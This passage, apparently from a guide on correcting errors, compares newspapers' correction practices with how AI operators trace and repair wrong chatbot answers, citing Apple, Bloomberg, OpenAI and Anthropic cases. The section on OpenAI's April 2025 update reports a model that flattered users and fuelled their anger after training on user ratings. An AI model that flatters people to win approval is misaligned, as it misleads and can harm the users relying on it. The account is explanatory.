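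Maier used ten of the 22 newspapers, including the Miami Herald, the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Wichita Eagle. Researchers had sent 3,600 of their stories to news sources, and about 69 percent of the sources replied, according to Slate. Those who replied marked 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories they returned. Maier counted only factual errors, which were mostly minor, such as a wrong age or job title, and he assumed the sources were right about all of them.

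The ten papers together had corrected just under 2 percent of their flawed stories, and the best of them had corrected only 4.2 percent. Newswatch reports that nearly all of them regularly invited readers to report mistakes, so the rate wasn't low simply because readers had nowhere to report errors.

The 2 percent correction rate covers errors whether or not the papers knew about them. The sources knew about all 2,615 errors, but only about 11 percent of the sources had told the newspaper. According to Maier in Nieman Reports, sources said they had informed the paper about errors in 130 stories, and 4 corrections followed (3.1 percent). The other 19 corrections were for the 1,090 stories that sources hadn't reported (1.7 percent). Someone else, perhaps a reader or the reporter, must have caught those errors.

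Sources reported errors in 130 stories and the papers corrected 19 others, so the papers knew about errors in at least 149 stories. If those were the only ones, the papers corrected 23 of 149, or 15 percent. The rate was lower if other people complained about further stories that the papers never corrected.

This assumes that all 130 complaints arrived and that someone recognized them as complaints. Slate writes that the 130 sources had asked for corrections, but Maier writes only that they had informed the newspaper. A source who says on the phone, "I'm actually the deputy director," has informed the newspaper, but a busy reporter may not take that as a request for a correction.

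### More reports or better handling

If every source who found an error had reported it, and the papers had still corrected 3.1 percent of the reported stories, they would have published about 38 corrections. They would have published far more if they had corrected every story that sources actually reported.

| Case | Stories corrected | Share of 1,220 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 23 | 1.9% |
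| Every source reports, papers respond as before | 38 | 3.1% |
| Sources report as before, papers correct every reported story | 149 | 12.2% |

The estimate of 38 corrections is very rough because it is based on only 4 actual corrections. The true rate for reported stories could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent, which would mean between 10 and 94 corrections. Even at 8 percent, more than nine in ten reported stories would have gone uncorrected. Maier's data can't show whether reporting an error made a correction more likely. At least eight of the ten papers belonged to one chain, Knight Ridder, so they may have shared habits that other newspapers didn't have.

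Some of the sources were probably wrong about the errors they claimed. The San Jose reporters had accepted 46 percent of claims of factual error. If the same share of the 1,220 stories contained an error, the papers corrected 23 of 561, or 4.1 percent. That rate is probably too high, because the average story had two claimed errors and deserved a correction if even one was real.

More reports can lead to more corrections at a paper that acts on them. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. By then it was inviting reports by email and a toll-free phone number. But an operator that improves its feedback button without changing how it handles the reports will probably get a result closer to the second row of the table than the third.

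### Why newspapers don't act on complaints

Most US newspaper editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows a detected error, according to surveys Maier cites in Nieman Reports. His figures contradict this. He and others have suggested several explanations, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Disagreement about the facts could explain about half of the uncorrected complaints. If reporters at the ten papers had judged complaints as the San Jose reporters did, they would have accepted about 60 of the 130 and rejected 70. The papers corrected only 4, which leaves about 56 complaints that reporters would have accepted but the papers left uncorrected. This estimate is rough because the San Jose reporters were answering a researcher's questionnaire, where admitting a mistake is easier than in print.

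Other complaints get lost. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that in 2009 The Washington Post's ombudsman, Andrew Alexander, found hundreds of unresolved correction requests, a few of them from 2004. The paper hadn't told some reporters that readers were disputing their stories, and staff weren't sure who was responsible for the requests. Many readers never heard whether the paper had rejected their complaint, or why.

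The Post gave 30 editors and other staff remedial training and cleared the backlog, but delays soon returned. A front-page story said that Chandra Levy, a murder victim, had interned in a congressman's office, when she had interned with the Federal Bureau of Prisons. The correction ran 45 days after a reader pointed out the error, according to iMediaEthics' *Washington Post Ombudsman Admits Errors Still Go Uncorrected For Long Periods*. A senior editor blamed the delays on workloads, a reorganization and a renovation that had moved staff around. The paper eventually agreed with the reader about Levy, so disagreement doesn't seem to explain that delay.

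Embarrassment is harder to document, since few people admit to it. *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era* (Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, 2012) argues that corrections columns have improved accuracy because no journalist likes to be exposed in front of colleagues. But fear of that exposure also gives journalists a reason not to disclose their mistakes.

Some news organizations have changed the facts in a story quickly but taken longer to admit the error. *Mistaken Nation* (Farhi, 2012) recounts how, in September 2012, The Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press reported that an Israeli named Sam Bacile had made an anti-Islamic video with backing from about 100 American Jews. Within hours both began to publish updates, which eventually made clear that the name was a pseudonym and that no Jewish backers were involved. They took a day to acknowledge that their first stories had been wrong.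 Embarrassment or the rush of a breaking story may have caused the delay.

Newsrooms also offered little incentive to correct errors. Alexander noted that reporters and editors could neglect correction requests with little consequence, and that performance reviews didn't usually cover corrections. Checking complaints about published stories also takes time away from reporting new ones.

Admitting errors can even put a reporter at a disadvantage. In an interview with Poynter (2012), Maier and Porlezza compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate.

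Suppose two reporters each make 20 errors a year, but one admits all 20 and the other admits 2. Anyone who judges them by their printed corrections will think the first is ten times as careless. If both admitted every error, they would look equally careful and readers would trust the paper more. But either could still look better by hiding a few errors.

People do judge newspapers by how many errors they correct. In 2007 Clark Hoyt, the public editor of The New York Times, called the paper's misspelled names a "cancer" that seemed to be getting worse, and counted 269 of them that year by early August. Slate replied that the number of misspellings the paper corrected probably reflected rigor rather than negligence. The papers in Maier's study made many errors but appeared accurate because they corrected so few.

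According to Maier, error rates fall markedly when newsrooms hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes. But if managers do this by counting printed corrections, they give reporters another reason to hide errors. Managers could instead count the complaints each reporter left unanswered.

### Errors that may not be worth correcting

Maier writes that it is not plausible, "or perhaps even desirable", for newspapers to detect and correct every error. By Slate's reckoning, the average paper would need 50 times as much space for corrections. A paper that prints two a day would have to print about 100, and readers would have to look for the correction of a wrong medicine dose among corrections of misspelled names. Online publishing removes the shortage of space, as Porlezza told Poynter, but readers' attention and staff time are still limited.

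Small errors may also be worth correcting. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl cite a 1999 report for a newspaper editors' society, based on focus groups and telephone surveys, which concluded that even misspelled words and bad apostrophes make readers doubt a newspaper's ability to get anything right. For an AI operator, a small error may also be a sign of a larger problem. For example, the faulty press release that gave Whitlock the wrong title could also contain a wrong phone number.

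An operator can reasonably leave some errors uncorrected if it decides to and records why. The ten newspapers are unlikely to have made such a decision about 126 of the 130 reported stories. Sources often didn't report errors they thought inconsequential, so the errors they did report were probably more serious than average. The papers seem to have been more likely to correct front-page stories and those with many or egregious errors, but 23 corrections are too few to rule out chance.

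### Apple's news alerts

In late 2024 Apple introduced an iPhone feature that used AI to group and shorten notifications, including those from news apps. On November 21, according to a screenshot a journalist posted, the feature turned a New York Times report about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". In December an alert under the BBC's name falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the head of an insurance company, had shot himself. The BBC reported that it had complained to Apple and that Apple declined to comment publicly.

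Apple didn't respond to the complaint until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The change might have spared the BBC some blame, but it wouldn't have made the alerts more accurate. After more criticism and another error, in a summary of Washington Post content, Apple turned the feature off for all news and entertainment apps, at least six weeks after the Netanyahu alert.

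Apple could hardly have disputed the facts, and it is unlikely to have missed a complaint from a national broadcaster. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that technology companies are under great pressure to be first with new features. That pressure would give a company a reason to keep a faulty feature running, but Bright was speaking as an outsider, and Apple didn't explain the delay.

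iPhone users could also report a bad summary from their own devices. Apple hadn't said how many did, so outsiders can't tell whether ordinary users had warned it before the BBC complained, or whether anyone had read their reports.

### Bloomberg's summaries

Bloomberg began putting AI-generated bullet points at the top of its articles in early 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly said that Donald Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times (2025) reported that another summary wrongly said the steelworkers' union opposed a mill owner's plans. It also found at least 20 articles whose summaries Bloomberg had taken down. Some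 of the notices gave the reason, but one mentioned only an unspecified "inaccuracy".

Bloomberg's 36 corrections in three months outnumber those that all ten newspapers in Maier's study published for their 1,220 flawed stories. But nobody outside Bloomberg knows how many summaries were faulty. The company said that 99 percent met its editorial standards. If the other 1 percent amounted to 36, Bloomberg would have published about 3,600 summaries, or 40 a day. A newsroom of its size probably published many more, so some substandard summaries may have stayed up. Not all of those would have contained a factual error, since Bloomberg took down one summary merely for lacking an attribution.

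Bloomberg also said that its journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication. In *Bloomberg and the Bots*, Darcy (2025) reports that staff said they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors. Both could be true if journalists can remove a bad summary but usually see it only after readers do.

Unlike Maier's reporters, these journalists had an incentive to report errors. When an inaccurate summary appears above a reporter's accurate article, a correction shows that the software made the mistake. That may be why Bloomberg corrected so many summaries, although their prominence may have helped too.

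### AI errors in newsrooms in 2026

In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee published an AI-rewritten version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell. One sentence conflated the experiences of different accusers, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The original reporters reviewed the article before publication and missed the mistake.

When someone noticed the problem, the paper removed the sentence without publishing a correction, apparently violating its owner's policy. An executive at the owner, McClatchy, said that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. McClatchy's and CJR's accounts differ on whether the sentence was ambiguous or false, but in either case readers who saw the original received no explanation.

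The New York Times was more open about a quotation it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. The words were actually an AI-generated summary of his views. The paper published a note that explained this and said the reporter should have checked the AI tool's output. But other reporters learned from the note that admitting such an error could bring a public reprimand.

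*AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) describes several cases of publications discovering problems with contributors. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist only when the name on an invoice didn't match. It then admitted publishing an AI-written column by a fake author. Wired had caught a supposed freelance journalist the same way in 2025. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT during editing, against its rules.

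Publications may find it easier to admit an outside contributor's mistake than one by their own staff or software, though the Times admitted the false quotation in an article by its own Canada bureau chief. A few well-known cases can't settle the question, because a silent fix becomes news only if someone spots it.

### Which explanations fit AI operators

Disagreement over the facts fits at least one AI case, Google's summaries about liver tests. Android Authority reported that Google disputed much of the criticism but removed the summaries for the flagged search phrases. An operator that does this can end a dispute about one phrase without deciding whether the complaint was right.

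Reports probably get lost at AI companies too, though no ombudsman has gone through an operator's files and published the results, as Alexander did at the Post. The person who reads a complaint about a chatbot often can't change the search sources or the model, and the engineers who can may never see the complaint. If a shop's chatbot runs on another company's model, the shop may have to pass the complaint on to that company.

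Personal embarrassment should matter less at an AI company than at a newspaper, because no employee wrote the wrong answer. But a company that has just promoted a new feature has its own reputation to protect, and admitting one wrong answer may make people doubt its other answers.

The prisoner's dilemma may fit AI companies even better than it fits reporters. If one company published how many wrong answers its users had reported and its competitors published nothing, that company could easily look like the least accurate. Legal pressure, however, may make ignoring errors more expensive. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, reported one example in June 2026.

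AI operators may also leave a known error uncorrected because they don't know what to change in the system. Newspapers rarely have this problem, since an editor who agrees that a job title is wrong can change it in a minute.

No AI operator appears to publish a figure that can be compared with the 3 percent correction rate in Maier's study. An operator could calculate one from its own records by counting the reported errors it accepted and how many of those it repaired. Outside researchers could estimate the rate by reporting 100 verified errors to each of several operators, then repeatedly asking the questions that produced those errors a month later to see which remained. Their estimate might be too high, since researchers would probably write clearer reports than most users do.

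In the water department case, the reviewer passes the accepted report to the team that maintains the search software. Managers judge the team by how quickly answers appear, and nobody on it is responsible for correcting wrong facts. The engineer who argued that Whitlock is the director in all but name puts the report at the bottom of the list. Six weeks later the clerk asks the chatbot again and gets the same wrong title.

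The operator could have assigned the report to one named person, set a deadline of perhaps two weeks for misleading errors, and had someone outside the team check on overdue reports. The Post tried something similar after its delays returned, when the senior editor Milton Coleman promised to follow up regularly on corrections. The person responsible for Whitlock's title would still have to find out why the chatbot gets it wrong.

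## Finding the cause and repairing the system

Whoever handles the report about Dana Whitlock's title has to find out why the chatbot gets it wrong. The quickest way is to ask the people who built the system what they think happened, but when newspaper researchers tried something similar, each group they asked gave a different answer.

### What people blame for errors

In the San Jose audit, Tillinghast asked news sources, reporters and editors what caused errors. Of the 89 sources who named a cause, 54 percent thought the reporter's haste was a likely one, and 31 percent said carelessness. Reporters called their own carelessness a probable cause of 68 percent of the errors they admitted. Eight of the nine editors who ran the city and metro desks blamed misunderstandings between reporters and sources.

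The reporters also explained their own errors differently from errors in general. For errors in general, 81 percent blamed a lack of time to get background information before an event, and only 35 percent blamed carelessness.

Tillinghast could check the theory that haste caused most errors, because the editors had recorded how much time reporters had for each story. At the afternoon paper, reporters had less than an hour to write 86 percent of their stories, compared with 16 percent at the morning paper. The errors that sources found hardly varied with deadline pressure, which suggests that haste didn't cause most of them. However, the two papers' reporters covered different subjects, which may have hidden an effect.

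In the later audits, news sources most often blamed errors on reporters not understanding the subject. Porlezza and colleagues report that sources gave this reason for 27.0 percent of the Swiss stories with errors and 25.9 percent of the US ones. Sources blamed deadline pressure for 23.2 and 18.9 percent, and wrong information from the source for only 1.7 and 0.9 percent.

The sources were judging themselves on that last point. Porlezza and colleagues also cite a 2002 study of German press agencies, which found that most factual errors were already in the press releases the agencies worked from. Agency copy differs from local news, but a source who gave a reporter the wrong date may well not know it, or not want to say so.

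An operator should treat any explanation of an error as a guess until the records support it. An engineer may be sure that the model made up Whitlock's title, even though the list of web pages the system read includes a press release with the wrong title.

### Newsroom error logs

Some newspapers kept records of how their mistakes arose. The Chicago Tribune's system, which dates from early 1996, was the best known. *To Err Is Human, To Correct Divine* (Shepard, 1998) describes how the people who had handled a faulty story discussed the error and filled in an electronic form. They recorded the error and the correct version, how the error occurred, how the newspaper learned of it, whether deadlines affected it, and how staff could have avoided it.

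The paper then put each error in one of six categories: newsgathering, editing, display (headlines and captions), outside suppliers, simple slips, and unavoidable errors such as a concert time that changed after printing. About half were newsgathering errors and 20 percent were display errors.

The forms still contained opinions, such as one reporter's view that four hours' sleep and a painful eye were to blame. But hundreds of forms together showed patterns that no single explanation could. Solomon reported on the radio programme On the Media that the Tribune found an unusual number of errors in obituaries, and that in one year about two thirds of them concerned the time or date of the memorial service or the names of the dead and their survivors. Staff could check those few details before printing, whatever had caused the errors. The paper held compulsory classes on writing obituaries and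 stopped using some of the freelancers who wrote them.

The evidence that logs reduce errors is weak. The Tribune aimed to cut newsgathering errors by 8 percent in 1998, to 356, which implies about 387 in 1997. If newsgathering errors were half of the total, the paper recorded roughly 770 errors in 1997. It recorded 599 in 2000, its lowest total since it began counting, but 691 in 2002, according to a Tribune column that the blog Contrafactos (2003) reprinted. Staff had found only 32 percent of the 2002 errors. Margaret Holt, who ran the system, had noticed that totals tended to fall when staff found a larger share, probably because people were paying more attention to accuracy.

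Other papers also reported declines. After The Cincinnati Enquirer began holding regular meetings about its errors, it acknowledged 301 in 1997, 9.6 percent fewer than the year before. The Spokesman-Review, in Washington state, published 519 corrections in 2005 and 263 in 2009.

None of these papers had a comparison group, and a newspaper can lower its count by looking less hard for errors. The Toronto Star's count rose. It published 403 print corrections in 2013, of which 274 were for writers' errors and 98 involved names or misidentified people, according to its public editor, English. By 2019 it was handling 1,595 corrections a year. In *Toronto Star's decade of corrections*, English told iMediaEthics that the likely reasons were better tracking, more content and less copy editing. A rising count can therefore reflect an improvement, such as better tracking, as well as a decline, such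 as less copy editing.

Few newspapers kept such records. Silverman (2012) knew of only four that still had error databases. His list omitted the Tribune, whose database was still in use five years later, according to CJR's *I know more about errors than anyone in Western civilization* (2017). By then, Holt had built a culture in which staff reported their own errors even when nobody had complained.

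An AI operator can log much of this automatically. Besides its records of each answer, it needs a dated list of every change to the system, because such changes often cause errors.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

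OpenAI traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

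An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 10 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60. The flattering answer starts to win when users' ratings count for more than about 29 percent.

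Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had, in effect, used users' approval both as part of the model's training and as a check on the result.

OpenAI monitored the model and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good, and to announce even small updates.

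The case suggests it is safer to train a model on error reports that someone has checked. A model trained on raw thumbs-down votes learns to avoid correct answers that users disliked, as well as its own errors.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users told Anthropic that its Claude models were giving worse answers. The company found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and began to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the findings.

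There were three separate faults, none of them in the models' weights. One began on August 5, when the software started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model, 0.8 percent at first, to servers set up for much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected, according to a summary of *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A user sent to a wrong server was likely to stay there, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

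The second fault was a wrong setting on some of the servers that use Google's chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to text fragments that should almost never appear, and odd characters appeared in answers between August 25 and September 2. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bug disrupted the step that picks the likeliest next fragments and affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ (2025).

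Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports didn't point to any single cause. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on September 18. It also said it would make its tests more sensitive and run them continuously on the live system.

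### The same company in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three more changes, all of which the company had made on purpose.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, but most users didn't change it, and the company restored the old default on April 7.

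On March 26, Anthropic changed how the program handled sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money when the user came back. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude no longer had the reasons for its actions and repeated itself. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

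On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the model's instructions to keep final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail, and text between steps to 25 words. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Engineers later removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop, and they took the line out.

The table gives the time from the start of each fault to its repair, except for the compiler bug, whose exact dates are less clear.

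| Fault | Began | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update (OpenAI) | April 24, 2025 | About April 29 | 5 |
| Requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Odd characters in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Reasoning cleared at every turn | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Limit on length of answers | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

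Anthropic knew what it had changed on March 4, so it didn't spend the longest delay in the table searching for the cause. The company thought the change was a reasonable tradeoff, but its users disagreed. The idle-session bug was hard to diagnose and took more than a week to find.

Anthropic credits users with making the repairs possible, particularly those who used the feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. It now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets. It also plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions and to release riskier changes gradually.

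These are the companies' own accounts, and companies choose which failures to explain. Anthropic said that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail (quoted in Willison, 2025). The cases also concern broad declines in quality, which produce many complaints at once. An error such as a wrong job title produces very few, so the operator has to trace it differently.

### Tracing a single wrong answer

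The engineer starts with the stored records of answers that called Whitlock the director. Suppose there are 40. In 38, the system had read the faulty press release before answering. In the other two, it hadn't searched the web.

This makes the press release the most likely cause but doesn't prove it, because the system might have read the press release and taken the title from somewhere else. So the engineer runs the same questions with the press release hidden and everything else unchanged. If the wrong title nearly disappears, the press release was the cause. The engineer then turns off search altogether. If the title is still sometimes wrong, the model learned the mistake in training.

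Anthropic found the harmful line in its instructions by removing one thing at a time. This method works less well when two causes overlap. If a second website had copied the press release, hiding either page alone might change nothing, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that neither page caused the error. Hiding both pages together is a useful check before ruling them out.

### Repairs that leave the model alone

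The most natural way to fix Whitlock's title is to correct the system's search sources. The operator can remove the press release in minutes, or ask the city to correct it, which may take weeks but also helps everyone else who reads it. Removing the press release would take out any useful information in it too, and it may be the only page that gives the department's emergency number. Adding the city's staff list to the sources avoids that problem, provided someone keeps the list up to date.

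Good sources can make a large difference. In the fact-checking test that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes, researchers gave models summaries of relevant articles from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. The summaries raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is roughly the most an operator could hope for, because PolitiFact had already researched the claims and written up the answers.

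Full Fact (2026) ran a test closer to everyday conditions. The charity asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published its own articles about them. Its August 2026 report lists 33 mistakes from before publication and six from after. Five of the six were earlier mistakes that at least one chatbot still made. Before publication, for example, four models described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, and afterwards two still did.

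The sixth was new. Grok had earlier generated a false claim that Zohran Mamdani said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok generated another, that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

The fall from 33 to six suggests that publishing a correction helps, but Full Fact had no comparison group of false claims that nobody had debunked. Other outlets may have published the truth in the meantime. Some of the improvement may also be chance, since Full Fact had found that chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. An operator could test for both effects by also asking, on the same days, about similar claims that no fact-checker had yet covered.

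Changing the instructions is just as fast, and it works even when the model doesn't search. But "Dana Whitlock is the deputy director" would be irrelevant to nearly every conversation and would become false if she were promoted. "Look up an official's title before stating it" would last longer and prevent similar errors about other people, though it would slow some answers. Even an instruction that looks harmless needs broad testing, as Anthropic's experience with a two-sentence limit on length shows.

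Blocking is the least precise repair, but an engineer can add a filter in minutes, so it suits an answer that could injure somebody. Filters easily block too much or too little. A rule against any answer that contains both "Whitlock" and "director" would also block the correct answer, that Whitlock is the deputy director. A rule against the exact sentence "Dana Whitlock is the director" would miss "Director Dana Whitlock". Google's removal of its liver test summaries also blocked too little, at least at first, because another wording of the query still produced one.

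An operator can also go back to an earlier version of the whole system. This is the best choice when a recent update caused the trouble and nobody yet knows how, because it doesn't require finding the cause. OpenAI needed about a day to do it, partly to avoid introducing new problems. Going back also removes every improvement in the update. The April update had included fresher data, so the older version may have been more out of date on some subjects. And if the older version also called Whitlock the director, going back to it wouldn't help her.

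### Retraining the model

If the model itself has learned a mistake, the operator can train it further on examples with the right answer. A few examples about Whitlock may teach the model only to repeat one sentence, so the training material should include many differently worded questions about her, along with questions about other officials whose titles must stay the same.

Training can take days or weeks, and the operator then has to test the whole model again. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year. An error that could only be fixed in the next update could easily last two months.

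Retraining makes more sense for a habit than for a single fact. Examples that teach a model to say when it isn't sure of someone's title could prevent thousands of errors, while examples about Whitlock prevent only one. But training can also change a habit that nobody meant to touch, as the flattering update showed. OpenAI still planned to use both training and instructions to steer the model away from flattery, according to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

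### Editing one fact in the model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known method for changing a single fact in a model's weights without retraining the model. The method treats one layer as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers *k* represents the subject, such as Dana Whitlock. Multiplying *k* by the layer's weights *W* gives another list, *Wk*, which represents what the model associates with her.

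The editor first finds a list *v* that makes the model say "deputy director". The weights then need to change so that *k* produces *v*, while other subjects produce almost the same output as before. The new weights are

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

where *u* is a version of *k* adjusted for the patterns common in ordinary text. For Whitlock herself, the added part is exactly *v* − *Wk*, so the layer now gives *v*. For any other input *m*, the output shifts by the same amount multiplied by *u*ᵀ*m* / *u*ᵀ*k*, a number that is 1 for an identical input and should be near 0 for an unrelated one.

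The formula also shows how a correction can be too weak or affect the wrong person. If a user writes "the Whitlock woman at the water department" and the multiplier for that wording is 0.3, only 30 percent of the correction is applied, and the system may still give her old title. If the multiplier for a colleague called Diana Whitlow is 0.6, 60 percent of the correction is wrongly applied to her.

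An edit takes seconds or minutes once the software is set up, but edits succeed far less often in realistic use than they did in early tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that those tests were too easy. The testers gave the model the correct answer's earlier words while it was still producing the answer, and cut it off at the right length. When the model had to answer on its own, as it would for a user, the success rate was 38.5 percent instead of the 96.8 percent reported earlier. The methods also failed badly after a thousand edits in a row, so an operator with a thousand errors to repair shouldn't rely on them.

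Editing one fact in a model can also leave related facts wrong. If Whitlock is the deputy director, somebody else is the director, and Whitlock reports to that person. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether 5,000 edits carried over to facts that followed from them. The editing methods they tried didn't consistently change the related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

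That result is old, and both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so editing may work better now. But an operator can already give the model the right fact through its search sources and remove it just as easily when the fact changes, so editing is hard to justify for correcting a job title.

### Checking that the repair worked

The engineer removes the press release, asks the chatbot about Whitlock, and gets the right title. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the chatbot was already right four times out of five.

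A proper check varies the wording. The operator can take 30 questions that people have asked, or reword the original 30 ways, and run each one ten times. The engineer who made the repair shouldn't choose the questions, because the repair may work only on wordings they already knew about. Each run should start a new conversation, because a chatbot that has just given the right title will probably repeat it. If possible, the operator should ask the old version the same questions on the same day. Otherwise the operator may credit the repair with an improvement that came from a change on the web.

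Suppose 3 of the 300 answers still give the wrong title. The error rate has then fallen from 20 percent to about 1 percent. With so few errors, the true rate could be between 0.2 and 2.9 percent, but even 2.9 percent would be a clear improvement. The actual range is somewhat wider because the 300 answers come from only 30 questions.

If all three errors came from the same question, which the system answered without searching, they match the two unexplained cases in the engineer's records. The engineer can add the instruction to look up officials' titles and run the 300 questions again. If there are no errors this time, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1 percent.

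The operator should also ask the chatbot about related facts, such as who the director is, who Whitlock reports to, and who the deputy directors of the city's other departments are. If the chatbot now calls every director a deputy director, the repair has done more harm than the original error.

The test should also include the resident's original question. A separate office handles damage claims, so the answer "Send your claim to Dana Whitlock, the deputy director" gives the correct title but still sends the claim to the wrong office. An engineer who tests only the job title could close the case without fixing the more harmful error.

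Testing a thousand error types with 300 answers each would require 300,000 answers. Software can produce them and, for something as simple as a job title, mark most of them against the known correct answer. The operator could keep the full test for severe and misleading errors and use 20 or 30 answers for minor ones, which is enough to notice a repair that has plainly failed.

The questions should then go into a permanent set that the operator reruns whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the search software. It should also rerun them every few months even if it has changed nothing, because websites change. Each question needs a date on which someone checks that the expected answer is still true. If Whitlock becomes director in June and the expected answer is still "deputy director", the test will mark the right answer as wrong, and an engineer may change the system to give the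 old title.

Suppose the operator switches to a new model in the spring and 12 of the 300 answers call Whitlock the director again, although the press release is still gone. The records show that the new model searches less often than the old one and relies more on what it learned in training, so the old repair, though still in place, no longer covers these answers. The engineer reopens the case and, before changing anything, checks how many other repairs depended on the system looking things up.

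## Telling people that an answer was wrong

The operator has to send a correction notice as well as remove the faulty press release, because removing it doesn't help the resident with the flooded basement, who has already sent the damage claim to Dana Whitlock. Researchers have studied what newspapers put in their correction notices, how readers respond and how few people see them.

### What a notice should contain

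A good notice covers what the error was, what the right information is, when the error appeared and how it happened. Readers need the date to work out whether they saw the mistake. The cause helps them judge what else might be wrong.

Few newspapers include all of this. Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University examined 600 corrections from 70 papers. Only 30 percent gave the date of the error, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007). Very few explained how the error happened, and almost none described what the paper would do to prevent another error. The corrections came from Regret the Error, a website where Craig Silverman highlighted newspapers' mistakes, so they may not have been typical.

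Zohar Kampf and Efrat Daskal of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem studied nearly 1,500 corrections from USA Today, Britain's Daily Express and Israel's Yedioth Ahronoth. Unlike Bugeja and Peterson, they found that the newspapers were good at indicating when the error had appeared (Poynter, 2014), though this may just reflect the habits of those three newspapers. Like Bugeja and Peterson, they found that newspapers rarely gave the cause of an error. Between 6 and 21 percent of the corrections, depending on the newspaper, made "no sense".

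Kampf and Daskal want newspapers to publish "thick" corrections, which accept responsibility, explain what went wrong in the newsroom, and identify the people harmed and whoever made the mistake. An AI operator can copy most of this, but it should probably leave out the engineer's name, because public blame gives staff a reason to hide the next error. If the operator doesn't know the cause, it should say so.

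### Printed notices, appended notes and silent changes

USA Today and the Daily Express printed their corrections in a fixed place, where regular readers could look for them. A note attached to an online story reaches only the few people who open it again. If the editor changes the text without adding a note, even those people may not realize that what they first read was false.

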